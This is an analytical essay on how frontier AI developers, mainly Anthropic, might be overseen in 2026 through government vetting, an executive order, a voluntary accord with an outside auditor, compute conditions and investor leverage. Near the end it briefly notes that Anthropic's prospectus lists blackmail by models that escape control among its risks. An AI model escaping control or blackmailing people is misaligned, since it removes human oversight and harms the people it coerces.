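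The threat of losing federal contracts is weak because the companies above the threshold depend least on federal money. A developer that had already lost its contracts, as Anthropic lost its military ones, would have little left to protect. The letter also proposed compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act, which the department had reportedly considered using to remove Anthropic's limits, and a new Commerce Department office with power to impose fines.

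A discretionary greenlight would also give officials a way to press developers on unrelated matters. Carson anticipated this and suggested that reviewers should step aside if their agency was in a contract dispute or lawsuit with the developer. That rule would have kept the Defense Department's reviewers from judging Claude, but reviewers at other agencies would still have been under pressure, because the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

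By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had shifted its emphasis to rules that bind every large developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), its blueprint for federal law, calls for minimum safety standards that developers' public frameworks would have to meet. The regulator could never lower a standard, states could demand more, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

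### The June order and the September accord

The White House issued an executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, apparently Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Developers seem to have no formal duty under it to submit models for testing. An August version of Third Way's case for compulsory vetting still describes submission to CAISI as voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, one of its policy fellows is working on a proposal to add independent assessment and published criteria to the order, which suggests that the order lacks them.

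Testing may be less voluntary in practice than the order's wording suggests. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. In June, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. If officials can hold back a model by such means, a developer has a strong reason to cooperate with testing regardless of what the order requires. But it cannot prepare a useful safety analysis if reviewers do not disclose their criteria.

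On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for oversight, but no court can enforce the accord. The accord is right to address independence, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the defence contractors' assessors. Agencies could easily strengthen the accord by making the auditor's report a condition of purchase, since every signatory has already accepted the principle of an outside audit.

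### Computing time and investors' terms

Some funders could attach conditions to public computing time instead of cash. This suits academics, because programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot supply them with computing power they could not otherwise afford. A condition on computing time would work much as Stanford's does on grants. It would not influence a frontier developer, because public computing time would be small relative to what such a company buys. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months. A government would have to offer $700 million of computing to cover 1 per cent of that year's bill.

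Investors supply sums large enough to give them influence over the largest AI developers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, more than 400 times the ceiling of its military contract. An investor could demand a safety analysis before buying shares, for much the same reasons as a public funder, but has to negotiate that right before investing.

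Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to demand a safety analysis after they invest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The main strategic partners hold shares without votes. This structure protects the company's safety policies from investors who want more evidence as well as from those who want faster growth. The trust could ask for an independent analysis, though thezvi doubts that it will act as a safety body.

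Selling shares to the public forces a company to describe risks. Anthropic's prospectus covers harm caused by its models, cyberattacks and blackmail by models that escape control, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. But a prospectus is about risks to the value of the shares. thezvi, who read it closely, thinks it plays down the danger to everybody else.
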